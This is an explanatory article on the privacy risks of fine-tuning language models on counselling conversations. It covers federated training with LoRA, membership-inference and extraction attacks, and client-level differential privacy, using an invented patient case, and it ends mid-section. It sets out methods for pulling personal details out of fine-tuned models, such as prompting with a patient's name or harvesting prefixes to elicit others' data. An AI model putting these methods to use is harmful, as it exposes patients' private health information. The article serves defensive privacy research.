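# Privacy risks of fine-tuning on sensitive personal dialogue: what differential privacy does and does not protect against

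## How a model is trained on conversations held by many parties

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller body of text so that it does one job better. For counselling, medical advice or customer support, the most useful text is a record of real conversations, and such records are spread across clinics, app companies and people's own phones. Federated learning lets these parties train one model together while each keeps its own text. They send a central server only the changes that training made to the model. Both those changes and the finished model can still contain traces of what people said. Client-level differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can depend on any one participant, protects against some of the ways a conversation can leak but not others.

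In an invented case, Denise Halloran has text sessions with a counsellor at a small clinic. In the third session she writes: "Denise Halloran here again. The psychiatrist says it's bipolar II. I can't tell Colm, he's drinking again and he still drives the school bus." The counsellor answers that it must be lonely to carry a bipolar diagnosis while worrying about Colm's drinking, and asks what she fears would happen if she told him. In other sessions Denise has mentioned that she runs the only pharmacy in a harbour village. Her file now holds her name, her diagnosis and a damaging fact about her husband, Colm, who has never dealt with the clinic. The clinic and nineteen others want a model that drafts replies for their counsellors, and Denise's sessions are in the training data.

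### Who trains on such conversations today

Companies already train on conversations like this one, and in the clearest cases a single company holds all of them. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface.

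OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT is trained further on users' conversations unless they opt out, while business customers are opted out by default. Even after a user opts out, clicking thumbs-up on one reply may allow the whole conversation to be used for training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users choose whether to allow training on their data, which is kept for five years if they do and 30 days if they don't. It also promised automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such filters work. King told ABC News, in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), that there is very little transparency about what companies remove before training.

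Those are general chatbots, where health is one subject among many. In June 2026, Talkspace, an American online therapy company, launched Tee, a chatbot it described as a fine-tuned large language model (Talkspace, 2026). Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, had told TD Cowen (2026) in March that the company was training the model on its own mental health database, on top of existing language models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described the data as about 450 million pieces, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes, from anonymised interactions that users had consented to share. The Chamber also noted that some legal observers doubt whether tools like Tee fully satisfy the de-identification rules of HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

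### Fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter

*A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, across billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then continues this training on text from a specific task.

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the software splits Denise's message into tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −ln(p) over the message, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "bus" a probability of 0.9 after "he still drives the school", that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives "bipolar" a probability of 0.02 after "The psychiatrist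 says it's", that token adds about 3.9. The software then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each trainable number in the model, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Tokens with low probabilities tend to influence these adjustments most, and in a counselling session they are often the ones that reveal private information.

Developers often score the model only on the counsellor's replies. This gives limited protection because the replies depend on what Denise wrote, and counsellors repeat their clients' words back to them, as hers did with the diagnosis and Colm's drinking.

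Changing every number in a large model is expensive, so most small participants would train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original model and adds a small correction to some of its weight matrices. If a frozen matrix W₀ has d rows and m columns, LoRA learns a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and m columns, where r is small, and the model computes with

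W = W₀ + BA.

The number of trainable values per matrix falls from d × m to r × (d + m). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, it falls from about 16.8 million to 65,536, a factor of 256. A clinic's computer and internet connection can handle that many values. But the adapter stores whatever the model learns from the clinics' transcripts, and 65,536 values is a lot of room compared with a 25-word message. A real adapter has more room still, because it covers many matrices.

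### One round of federated learning

The twenty clinics could pool their transcripts on one server and fine-tune there, but privacy law such as the EU's GDPR often restricts this, and the server would become a very attractive target for attackers. Each clinic could also train alone, but then each model would be trained on data from few patients. Wu and colleagues cite a result in which locally trained models scored up to 7% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than models trained in a federation.

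Federated learning sits between the two. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current adapter to every clinic. Each clinic already has a copy of the frozen base model.
2. Each clinic trains the adapter on its own transcripts, for one or more passes. Denise's sessions enter here, mixed with those of the clinic's other patients.
3. Each clinic sends its trained adapter back. The server knows which adapter it sent out, so it can subtract and obtain the update, meaning the change that local training made.
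4. The server averages what it received and begins the next round with the result.

If there are K clinics and clinic i returns the numbers θᵢ, the new shared adapter is θ = (1/K) Σ θᵢ. Many systems instead give more weight to participants with more data. If twenty clinics are weighted equally, the update from Denise's clinic has a weight of one twentieth. This dilutes her influence in a single round, but training takes many rounds, and her sessions can be used in each one.

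*FedMentalCare* (Sarwar, 2025), a proposal for fine-tuning language models on mental health text held on devices such as phones, follows this procedure almost line for line. Sarwar makes a common overstatement in writing that the approach "ensures data privacy" because user data stay on the device. In the published algorithm, the server receives each client's parameters separately, and no step limits them, adds noise to them or encrypts them. The paper mentions differential privacy and secure aggregation (a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates) as existing techniques, but leaves the integration of differential privacy to future work.

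Sarwar's experiments could not have tested the claim either, because they included no attack on the updates or on the finished model and so did not measure privacy. They measured how well models sorted 3,553 labelled passages from Dreaddit, a collection of public Reddit posts, into stressed and not stressed. A federated version of BERT, an older and small language model, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80.4, against 81.9 for the centralised version, so federation lowered the score only slightly for that model.

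Because the clinic keeps its transcripts local, someone who breaks into the server won't find them there. But the clinic computes its update from those transcripts, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct text from an update.

### Why dialogue is harder to protect than a row in a table

A hospital's table has fixed columns and one patient per row, so a data officer can delete the names, replace each date of birth with a decade, and know roughly what remains. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that ordinary language lacks this structure. People tell secrets in free prose, without a format that software could search for, and one secret often belongs to several people and appears in several places.

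In their example, Alice texts a friend about her divorce. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave the friend's reply, which reveals the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation would not remove the news from another one, where the friend passes it on. Similarly, the counsellor's reply in Denise's file repeats the diagnosis. Colm's drinking appears in the file of a woman who had her own reasons for mentioning it, and it might appear again in his sister's file at a different clinic.

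Conversations also tend to include reasons that a form would leave out. King and colleagues contrast knowing that someone is HIV-positive with knowing that the person was infected by injecting drugs. People also keep talking for months. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages.

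They then removed the messages in which people openly described themselves and asked a language model to guess each of 1,057 users' country, gender and age bracket from the rest. It scored 0.86, 0.76 and 0.51 respectively on a weighted F1 measure, where 1 is perfect. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the signal for country and gender. The filter looked only for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so ordinary mentions of places may explain part of the result for country. The model also relied on stereotypes. It misclassified half of the women as men and identified nobody aged 45 or over.

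The usual remedy is to remove names, but Denise's message would still describe a woman with bipolar II whose husband drives a school bus and drinks. Combined with the village pharmacy mentioned in another session, those details would let anyone in the village identify them both.

Strangers can increasingly identify people from redacted transcripts too. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave the 24 interviews that mentioned published work to a language model with web search, and linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than half a dollar and took about four minutes. In several cases the project could be identified only by combining details from several answers, which the interviewer had drawn out with follow-up questions, and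 counselling consists largely of such questions.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built a larger test from 822 synthetic interviews about real people, so they knew the right answer each time. They masked named entities in a sample of the transcripts that models had already identified, and at least one attacking model still identified 85.3% of the sample. That rate does not apply to all 822 interviews, across which the best single configurations succeeded about 48% of the time. The subjects were also people who had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own web pages. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Denise has no web page that mentions her marriage, so a stranger with a search engine would probably struggle to identify her, but a customer at the pharmacy could do so readily.

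Heavier editing can damage the data. *Anonpsy* (2026), a framework for de-identifying psychiatric case histories, notes that masking tools work word by word and miss the structure of events, while free rewriting by a language model can lose clinically important details. If an editor changes Denise's diagnosis or moves Colm's relapse to a different month, the model learns from a case that never made sense. Actual policies often require much less editing than this. Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (November 2026 version) describes de-identified or aggregated data for research use as data from which direct identifiers, such as names and contact details, have been removed.

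### Who might learn about Denise

Whether a safeguard works depends on who is trying to get past it. Six parties have different views of the same training run.

| Who | What they see | What they might try |
|---|---|---|
| A user of the finished model | Replies to any prompt, and sometimes the probabilities behind them | Type "Denise Halloran's diagnosis is" and read on |
| Someone who holds the model's weights | The base model and the adapter | Compute how likely "bipolar II" is with and without the adapter, as many times as they like |
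| Another client | The shared adapter in every round, and its own update | Subtract its own part and study the rest |
| An honest but curious server | Each clinic's update in each round, with the sender's identity | Follow the procedure correctly, but try to rebuild text from what arrives |
| A malicious server | The same, plus control over what it sends out | Send a clinic an altered model whose update gives away more |
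| Staff at Denise's clinic | The transcripts | Open her file |

Another clinic knows the average θ and its own contribution, so if the average is unweighted and everyone takes part, it can compute Kθ − θ_own, the sum of what all the others sent. With twenty clinics, this sum combines nineteen contributions, but with two, it is exactly the other clinic's adapter. Secure aggregation would not prevent this, because the clinic starts from the average that everyone receives. The six can also combine their access. For example, the company that runs the server may well hold the finished weights and use the model too.

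Changing the training procedure does not protect the stored text from the clinic's own staff or anyone else who can access it. King and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI disclose in their policies that human reviewers may read users' chats, and contract workers for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information. Courts can also order the text to be disclosed. In *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*, Proof News described a nurse practitioner who brought a pregnancy discrimination claim against her former employer. The employer's lawyers obtained a court order for her Talkspace records, including messages to her therapist about her worries over her marriage. Her lawyer pointed out that an ordinary therapy session would have left no such written record. A clinic in a federation keeps the same kind of record on its own premises for as long as it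 wants to train on it.

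## How a fine-tuned model reveals the conversations it was trained on

Even if the server deletes every update once the twenty clinics have finished training, someone with access to the finished model could still learn about Denise in two ways. If they already have a piece of text, they can use membership inference to find out whether it was in the training data. Otherwise, they can try extraction, which means prompting the model until it produces training text. Both attacks depend on memorisation, which means that the model has retained particular training texts as well as general patterns, such as how counsellors tend to phrase a question.

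Fine-tuning makes memorisation more likely. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) point out in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* that membership inference often fails on a large model's pre-training text, which is enormous and used for only a few passes. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, and developers often train on them for several passes.

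### Membership inference, step by step

The attacker needs a candidate text and the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to each token in it. Many of the stronger attacks also use the base model's probabilities for the same tokens, and the base model is often public. Anyone with the weights of both models, including every clinic in the federation, can compute these probabilities. Remote users can sometimes get them too. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard software for serving models has an option that returns them.

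The attacker first computes the fine-tuned model's loss on a text, averaged over the tokens so that long and short texts are comparable. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is evidence that the text was one of them. The evidence is weak because some texts are predictable for any model. To correct for this, the attacker also computes the loss under the base model and measures how far it fell during fine-tuning. The figures below are invented.

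| Text | In the training data? | Loss, base model | Loss, fine-tuned model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise's message about her diagnosis and Colm | Yes | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| A paragraph from a public leaflet on sleep | No | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A message from a patient at a clinic outside the federation | No | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The leaflet looks most like training data if we consider only the fine-tuned model's loss. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on all three texts because the model gets better at predicting talk about health in general, but the loss falls most for Denise's message. It falls by 1.3, which means that the fine-tuned model gives her tokens about 3.7 times the probability that the base model did, on geometric average.

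The attacker then needs a threshold. One way to set it is to score 1,000 similar messages known not to be in the training data and pick the value that only ten of them exceed. If that value is 1.1, the attacker treats every text with a larger fall as training data and accepts a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Denise's message exceeds the threshold, so the attacker correctly concludes that the clinics trained on it.

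Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can make an attack much more effective. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tests an attack on two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With the base model for comparison, the attack had an average AUC of 0.902 on one model and 0.942 on the other. Without it, the averages were 0.609 and 0.638, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

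Although the attacker in the example already had Denise's message, a match also reveals where the text came from. Suppose an employer finds several paragraphs on a work laptop in which an employee describes having slipped again and feeling ashamed. The paragraphs could be about a diet. But if the employer can match them to a model trained entirely on data from an addiction clinic, the employer learns that the employee was a patient there. An attacker who lacks the exact text but has other samples of a person's writing may still be able to infer that the person contributed to the training data, which affects how a privacy guarantee should count people.

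### Why the false-alarm rate matters

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would wrongly flag half of all non-members, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. An attack that identified 10% of patients with certainty and guessed at random about the rest would have an AUC of only 0.55 (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5).

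A high AUC can also mislead. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, attacked models fine-tuned on HealthCareMagic, a collection of real exchanges between patients and doctors. On one of these models, an attack that used a separately trained reference model for comparison had an AUC of 0.870, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it detected only 1.2% of the members, barely more than the 1% expected from guessing. The researchers' own attack had an AUC of 0.942 and detected 17.2% at the same false-alarm rate.

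Suppose someone tests 10,000 messages, of which 100 were in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attack would wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900 messages as training data. The reference attack would correctly flag about one of the 100 training messages, and the attack by Lu and colleagues about 17. Most of the flagged messages would be false alarms with either attack, so an attacker who needs to be sure would have to choose a stricter threshold or find other evidence.

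Lu and colleagues' method does not need the base model. Its most successful form puts an altered version of an exchange before the original and measures how much this raises the probability of the doctor's reply. The probability rises less if the model has already learned the reply. The attack worked even though Lu and colleagues computed the fine-tuning loss only on the doctors' replies and left out the patients' messages.

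Numbers like these are meaningful only if the members and non-members are otherwise alike. If the non-members come from a later year or cover other topics, an attack can succeed by recognising the year or the topic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, warn that such subtle differences have undermined earlier evaluations, and that "blind" methods that never query the model can outperform published attacks on the same benchmarks. Lu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both checked for this with a classifier that uses only which words a text contains. Its AUCs were close to 0.5, so their attack results reflect something in the models.

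### Two attacks from 2026

Averaging the loss over a whole text discards information about individual tokens. Ilić and colleagues' attack, EZ-MIA, uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Training pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gave a low probability. If that probability is p, the push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1 for "bus" in Denise's message and 0.98 for "bipolar". After training, the probability of "bipolar" might have risen from 0.02 to 0.1 and still be lower than that of "anxiety". The model's top prediction would then be wrong, but a comparison with the base model would show the rise.

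At each wrong guess, the attack computes

δ = ln p(fine-tuned) − ln p(base),

which for "bipolar" is ln(0.1/0.02), or about 1.6. It adds up all the increases to get P and the sizes of all the decreases to get N, and the score is P/N. If the increases in Denise's message came to 6 and the decreases to 2, it would score 3. Texts from outside the training data receive no direct push, so their increases and decreases should be closer to balance.

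Ilić and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training texts and 10,000 others, each 128 tokens long. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on XSum, a collection of news articles. After full fine-tuning, which can change every number in the model, EZ-MIA detected 82.6% of the training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. After fine-tuning with LoRA, it detected 1.5%. They repeated the comparison on two larger models.

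| Model (parameters) | Fine-tuning | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
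| Llama-2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA helps at every model size, but less as the models grow. It cuts detection by a factor of 55 for GPT-2 and about 6 for Llama-2. The clinics would probably choose a model at least as large as Llama-2, since much smaller ones write poor replies. The benefit also varies with the text. On AG News, a collection of short news items, the attack detected 46.7% of the training texts in a Llama-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA. All of the LoRA results in the table use rank 16, the only setting tested.

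More passes over the data also make training examples easier to detect. In a smaller test on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate was 54.1% after one pass and 90.2% after three. This is a concern for federated learning, which trains over many rounds. The same test suggests that it is hard to tell whether a single message was in the training data. The non-members that set off false alarms averaged 94 tokens, against 363 for non-members overall, so a match on a 25-word message would be weak evidence.

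Chen and colleagues measured the change in loss for about 10 million tokens. Loss fell by an average of 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, a gap small enough that a few extreme tokens could easily obscure it. The largest falls were on words that were common throughout the fine-tuning data. In counselling transcripts, these might be words like "anxiety" or "coping", which become more predictable in every patient's messages, whether or not the model trained on them.

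Their attack therefore counts how often the loss falls, regardless of how far. It slides a short window along the text one token at a time and checks whether the fine-tuned model's total loss inside the window is lower than the base model's. A message of 100 tokens has 97 windows of four tokens. If the loss is lower in 80 of them, the score for that window size is 80/97, or 0.82. One token with an extreme change in loss can affect at most four of these windows. The final score averages the results for several window sizes between 2 and 40 tokens.

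Across eleven datasets, the window-based attack detected 14.6% of members on average at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. Six of the datasets were synthetic text, such as machine-written lessons and stories, and the others included Reddit posts and product reviews. The texts were at least 512 tokens long, closer in length to part of a counselling session than to a single message.

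### Memorisation and extraction

Extraction is a greater threat to someone like Denise, because the attacker doesn't need a copy of her message. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model the opening of a training text and checking whether it produces the rest. In Denise's case, the attacker would type "Denise Halloran here again. The psychiatrist says it's" and read the continuation.

The test works best with text that could not have appeared in the model's earlier training, so researchers plant strings in the fine-tuning data. An invented identity number is easy to recognise in the output, but it doesn't resemble conversation. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) instead planted material from a collection of 1,304 medical records describing 296 patients among ordinary medical questions and answers.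 They repeated 30% of the records ten times. After training, they gave the models openings of 10 to 500 tokens and compared the next 50 tokens with the real record. Before fine-tuning, the models had reproduced fewer than 0.06% of the continuations word for word, so almost all of the copying afterwards came from fine-tuning.

One experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on pooled data, without federation, and varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many trainable parameters the adapter has. The table shows the share of continuations that the model reproduced either exactly or closely enough to score above 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap.

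| LoRA rank | Exact, records not repeated | Exact, records repeated ten times | Close, records repeated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 37.9% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 58.1% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 62.3% |

At rank 64, the model reproduced repeated records about seventy times as often as other records. Counselling data can easily contain such repeats. If the clinic's software puts the same background paragraph at the top of each session file, Denise's diagnosis enters the training data once per session. Deleting duplicate paragraphs would solve that problem, but Denise also explains her situation again in new words whenever something changes, and a search for duplicates would miss those explanations.

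The rank mattered almost as much. Rank 16, the only rank at which Ilić and colleagues tested LoRA, produced very little exact copying here, whereas rank 64 exposed a fifth of the repeated records. The higher ranks did little for the model's usefulness, as accuracy on medical questions stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 throughout. A clinic that cares about privacy has good reason to keep the rank low, but patients learn little from hearing that it used LoRA unless it also gives the rank.

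Counting only exact copies understates the leakage. At rank 16, the share of close copies was twenty times the share of exact ones. Even the looser measure depends on shared words, so it might well miss a paraphrase of Denise's story that could identify her just as surely as a copy.

Longer openings also led to more copying. The worst figures are therefore less alarming than they look, because someone who can type in 500 tokens of Denise's file already knows a good deal about her. The attackers who worry patients most, such as a curious relative, would usually have only a name and a few facts.

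### What federated training changes

In the main experiment by Bossy and colleagues, three clients used federated learning to fine-tune models together over five rounds. Each client held a different set of medical questions and answers, and the patient records were distributed among them. LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with full fine-tuning, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The reduction was large for Llama 2 7B but smaller for Mistral 7B, a model of the same size, and the researchers could only guess why. Federation itself also reduced memorisation in most cases, but full fine-tuning still left rates that the researchers call alarming, and memorisation rose with every round.

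The federation had only three clients, each with a different kind of data, and earlier research had found that such differences reduce memorisation. Federated training might reduce it less across twenty counselling clinics with similar patients.

In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit from federation. They divided HealthCareMagic's dialogues among three clients by medical topic, with 27,000 training dialogues each, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for three rounds. They then prompted it with the first 30 tokens of patients' messages and used a plagiarism detector to check the output for exact copies, paraphrases and similar ideas from other parts of the training data.

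About 1.5% of the prompts led to a match with text from the same client, and 1.4% to a match with text from a given other client. In total, 4.0% of prompts led to at least one match with the federated model, compared with 3.4% with a model trained on the pooled dialogues. When the attacker sampled the model's output with a different common method, the same-client rate rose to 3.8% and the cross-client rate to 3.0%.

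The 1.4% figure is not a reliable measure of how many prompts exposed a patient at another clinic. In one published example of an exact match, the model wrote about "high blood pressure, high cholesterol, and triglycerides", almost the same words a patient had used, but thousands of patients could have written that. The main results do not include the same test on the untuned model, so they don't distinguish memorisation from ordinary medical phrasing. The two rates are also similar, which suggests that much of the overlap is generic, since a model that was reproducing individual files should produce many more matches when the prompts come from those files.

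The studies also disagree about prompt length, probably because they defined success differently. Udsa and colleagues found that shorter prompts led to more matches, while Bossy and colleagues found the opposite. Bossy and colleagues counted a success only if the model completed one particular record, and more context helps with that. Udsa and colleagues accepted a match with any text in a large sample, and a short prompt leaves the model free to produce common phrases.

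Neither study involved an attacker deliberately looking for personal details. *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack, using Chinese court documents divided among five clients who fine-tuned a shared model with LoRA. One client, acting as the attacker, found every name, address, birthday and similar detail in its own documents and collected the 50 tokens before each one. It then used these passages as prompts, assuming that words that introduce a name in one court's files would also introduce names from another's. A clinic in a similar group could do the same with the greetings in its own transcripts.

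The attacker tried to extract 8,870 personal details that appeared in one other client's data but not in its own. With about 71,000 prompts and 15 attempts at each, Qwen1-8B produced 22.9% of these details. With about 3 million prompts and some extra training on the attacker's own documents, it produced 56.6%.

These percentages greatly overstate what fine-tuning leaked. When the researchers ran the attack with the smaller set of prompts on Baichuan2-7B, another of their models, they recovered 2,568 details after fine-tuning and 2,566 from the untuned model, with 2,161 in common. In a similar comparison on Qwen1-8B, fine-tuning raised the count by only about 7%. Replacing the labelled details in the training data with asterisks reduced the number recovered from Qwen1-8B only from 2,034 to 2,017.

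Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen many of these public documents in pre-training, and that their labels had missed some details. To rule out earlier exposure, they attacked two models that had not been pre-trained on Chinese legal documents and recovered 23% and 26% of the details after one round of fine-tuning. But once a model has learned what a court document looks like, an attacker who makes a million attempts will also guess common names and birthdays by chance. The attacker has no list of correct answers to check the guesses against, and a birthday without a name is of little use. The attack never recovered longer items, such as medication records, when only exact matches counted.

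Of the three federated studies, the one by Bossy and colleagues gives the best evidence that fine-tuning itself exposes private records, because its untuned models produced almost none of the planted text. Denise can also take some reassurance from its results if her clinic uses a low rank and doesn't repeat her details.

### Why a low measured rate is not a limit

LoRA usually reduced leakage in these tests, and federation sometimes did. But neither technique guarantees an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, and neither does a low leakage rate in a test.

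A privacy test can underestimate the risk because it measures only how well a particular attack works. On the same GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the best earlier attack that Ilić and colleagues tried detected 17.5% of the training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while EZ-MIA detected 66.3%. A clinic that had tested its model with only the older attack would have underestimated the risk by a factor of almost four.

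Attacks have continued to improve. Three months after EZ-MIA, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, replaced the hand-designed score with a classifier that learns to recognise members. Anyone can generate training examples for the classifier by fine-tuning a model on known texts. They trained it only on transformers, but it also worked on models with other architectures. It reached an AUC of 0.865 on computer code after training only on ordinary language. The clinics can't recall a model once they have released its weights, so it will remain exposed to attacks invented later.

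An average rate is also a poor measure of any one person's risk. If a model is trained on one record from each of 10,000 patients and reproduces 0.6% of the records, about 60 patients are exposed. Patients with unusual histories may well be among them, and the clinic can't tell Denise in advance whether she will be.

Bossy and colleagues describe LoRA's protective effect as largely empirical and warn against treating LoRA as a cure for memorisation. As a possible explanation of their results, they discuss research showing that LoRA behaves approximately like training with random noise, with more noise at lower ranks. For a guaranteed limit on memorisation, the clinics would have to restrict how much any one participant's data can change the model, and add enough noise to obscure the change that remains.

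## How client-level differential privacy works and what it bounds

Suppose the clinics train their model twice, once with Denise's clinic and once without it. If the two models differ in some recognisable way, anyone who examines the released model can work out whether her clinic took part, and perhaps what its transcripts contain. Differential privacy adds randomness to the training so that the two runs have similar probabilities of producing any given model.

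Two groups applied this idea to whole clients in late 2017. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, wanted to train a next-word predictor for phone keyboards. They argued that protecting single training examples was not enough, because one person contributes thousands of them and may type the same sensitive phrase several times. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, proposed a similar method and called its protection client-level. McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, DP-FedAvg, is still the usual starting point, and *DP-LAC* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the clipping limit automatically, calls it the de facto standard.

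### The definition

Let M be the training procedure and D the data of all the clients together. Let D′ be the same data without anything from one client. D and D′ are called neighbouring datasets. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, taken in either order, and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the random numbers drawn during training, while the data stay fixed. S can be any set of models, such as all those that would complete "Denise Halloran's diagnosis is" with "bipolar". Suppose training without the data from Denise's clinic would produce such a model in one run in 1,000. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, training with the clinic's data would produce one in at most about 2.7 runs in 1,000.

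The budget ε is an exponent, so its size is easy to misjudge. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1, about 20 when ε is 3, and about 2,981 when ε is 8. If ε and δ were both 0, what the clients wrote would not affect the probability of any resulting model, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

The second number, δ, is an allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε rule. It has to be very small, as an example in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows. A procedure picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record. Changing one person's data affects the output only if the procedure picks that person, which has probability 1/n. The procedure therefore meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes someone completely every time. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a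 practical guide written at Google, repeats the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/n. With a million clients and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the definition alone would allow ten clients to be identified on average.

Training with Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way. It needs a δ above zero because extreme noise values can produce rare outputs that are far more likely with a client's data than without it. For Gaussian noise, one can always choose a smaller δ by accepting a larger ε.

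Two privacy budgets are comparable only if they use the same kind of neighbour. The version above adds or removes a client. Another version replaces one client's data with different data, which can change the result about twice as much. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore say that the same ε is a guarantee roughly twice as strong under replacement. If Denise's clinic takes part but leaves out her sessions, it replaces its contribution with a slightly different one. The add-or-remove version counts this as removing one client and adding another, so the ε for her own presence is about double the stated figure.

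### One round with clipping and noise

DP-FedAvg changes the ordinary federated round in three places: the choice of clients, the size of their updates and the averaging. With K clients in total, a round goes like this:

1. The server selects each client independently with probability q, so it expects qK of them.
2. Each selected client downloads the current adapter and trains it on its own conversations.
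3. The client computes its update Δ and the update's length ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers. If the length exceeds a limit C, the client scales the whole update down to that length. In symbols, it sends Δ × min(1, C/‖Δ‖).
4. The server adds up the clipped updates.
5. For each number in the sum, the server draws a random value from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation zC, and adds it. The constant z is called the noise multiplier.
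6. The server divides the result by qK and applies it to the shared adapter.
7. A program called a privacy accountant works out how much of the budget the training has used so far, and the next round begins.

For example, an update of only two numbers, (3, 4), has a length of 5. With C = 1, the client clips it and sends (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction but has a length of 1. Clipping does not change an update that is already shorter than C.

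In step 6, the server divides by the expected number of clients because the actual number changes when a client joins or leaves. McMahan and colleagues also analysed dividing by the actual number, subject to a minimum. When that minimum equalled the expected number, their limit on one client's influence was twice as large, and they found no gain in accuracy to compensate.

In this version, the server receives each update before adding the noise, so the guarantee limits what people who see the result of the round can learn about a client, but not what the server can learn.

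### Why clipping comes before noise

The amount of noise the server needs depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one client can change the sum. Clipping limits this change to at most C, whatever the client's conversations contain. To hide it, the server adds noise with a standard deviation of zC, which is proportional to that limit.

Without clipping, there is generally no such maximum. One clinic might treat patients who write in a language that none of the other clinics' patients use, and its update might have a length of 1,000 when the others are close to 1. Noise scaled to the typical clinic's update would not hide this one. Clipping the total after adding the noise would not help, because that would shrink the update and the noise by the same factor.

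A low limit C shortens many updates and pulls the model away from what it would have learned from those clients' data, but a high limit requires more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. McMahan and colleagues chose the limit by experiment. Early in training, values between 10 and 12.6 worked well for their model. After about 4,900 rounds, lowering the limit to 7.9 and reducing the noise in proportion gave better results at the same privacy loss per round.

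### Why more clients make the guarantee cheaper

Step 6 divides both the updates and the noise by the expected number of clients. As more clients join, the average update stays about the same size because each client contributes an update, but the noise in the average, zC/(qK), shrinks.
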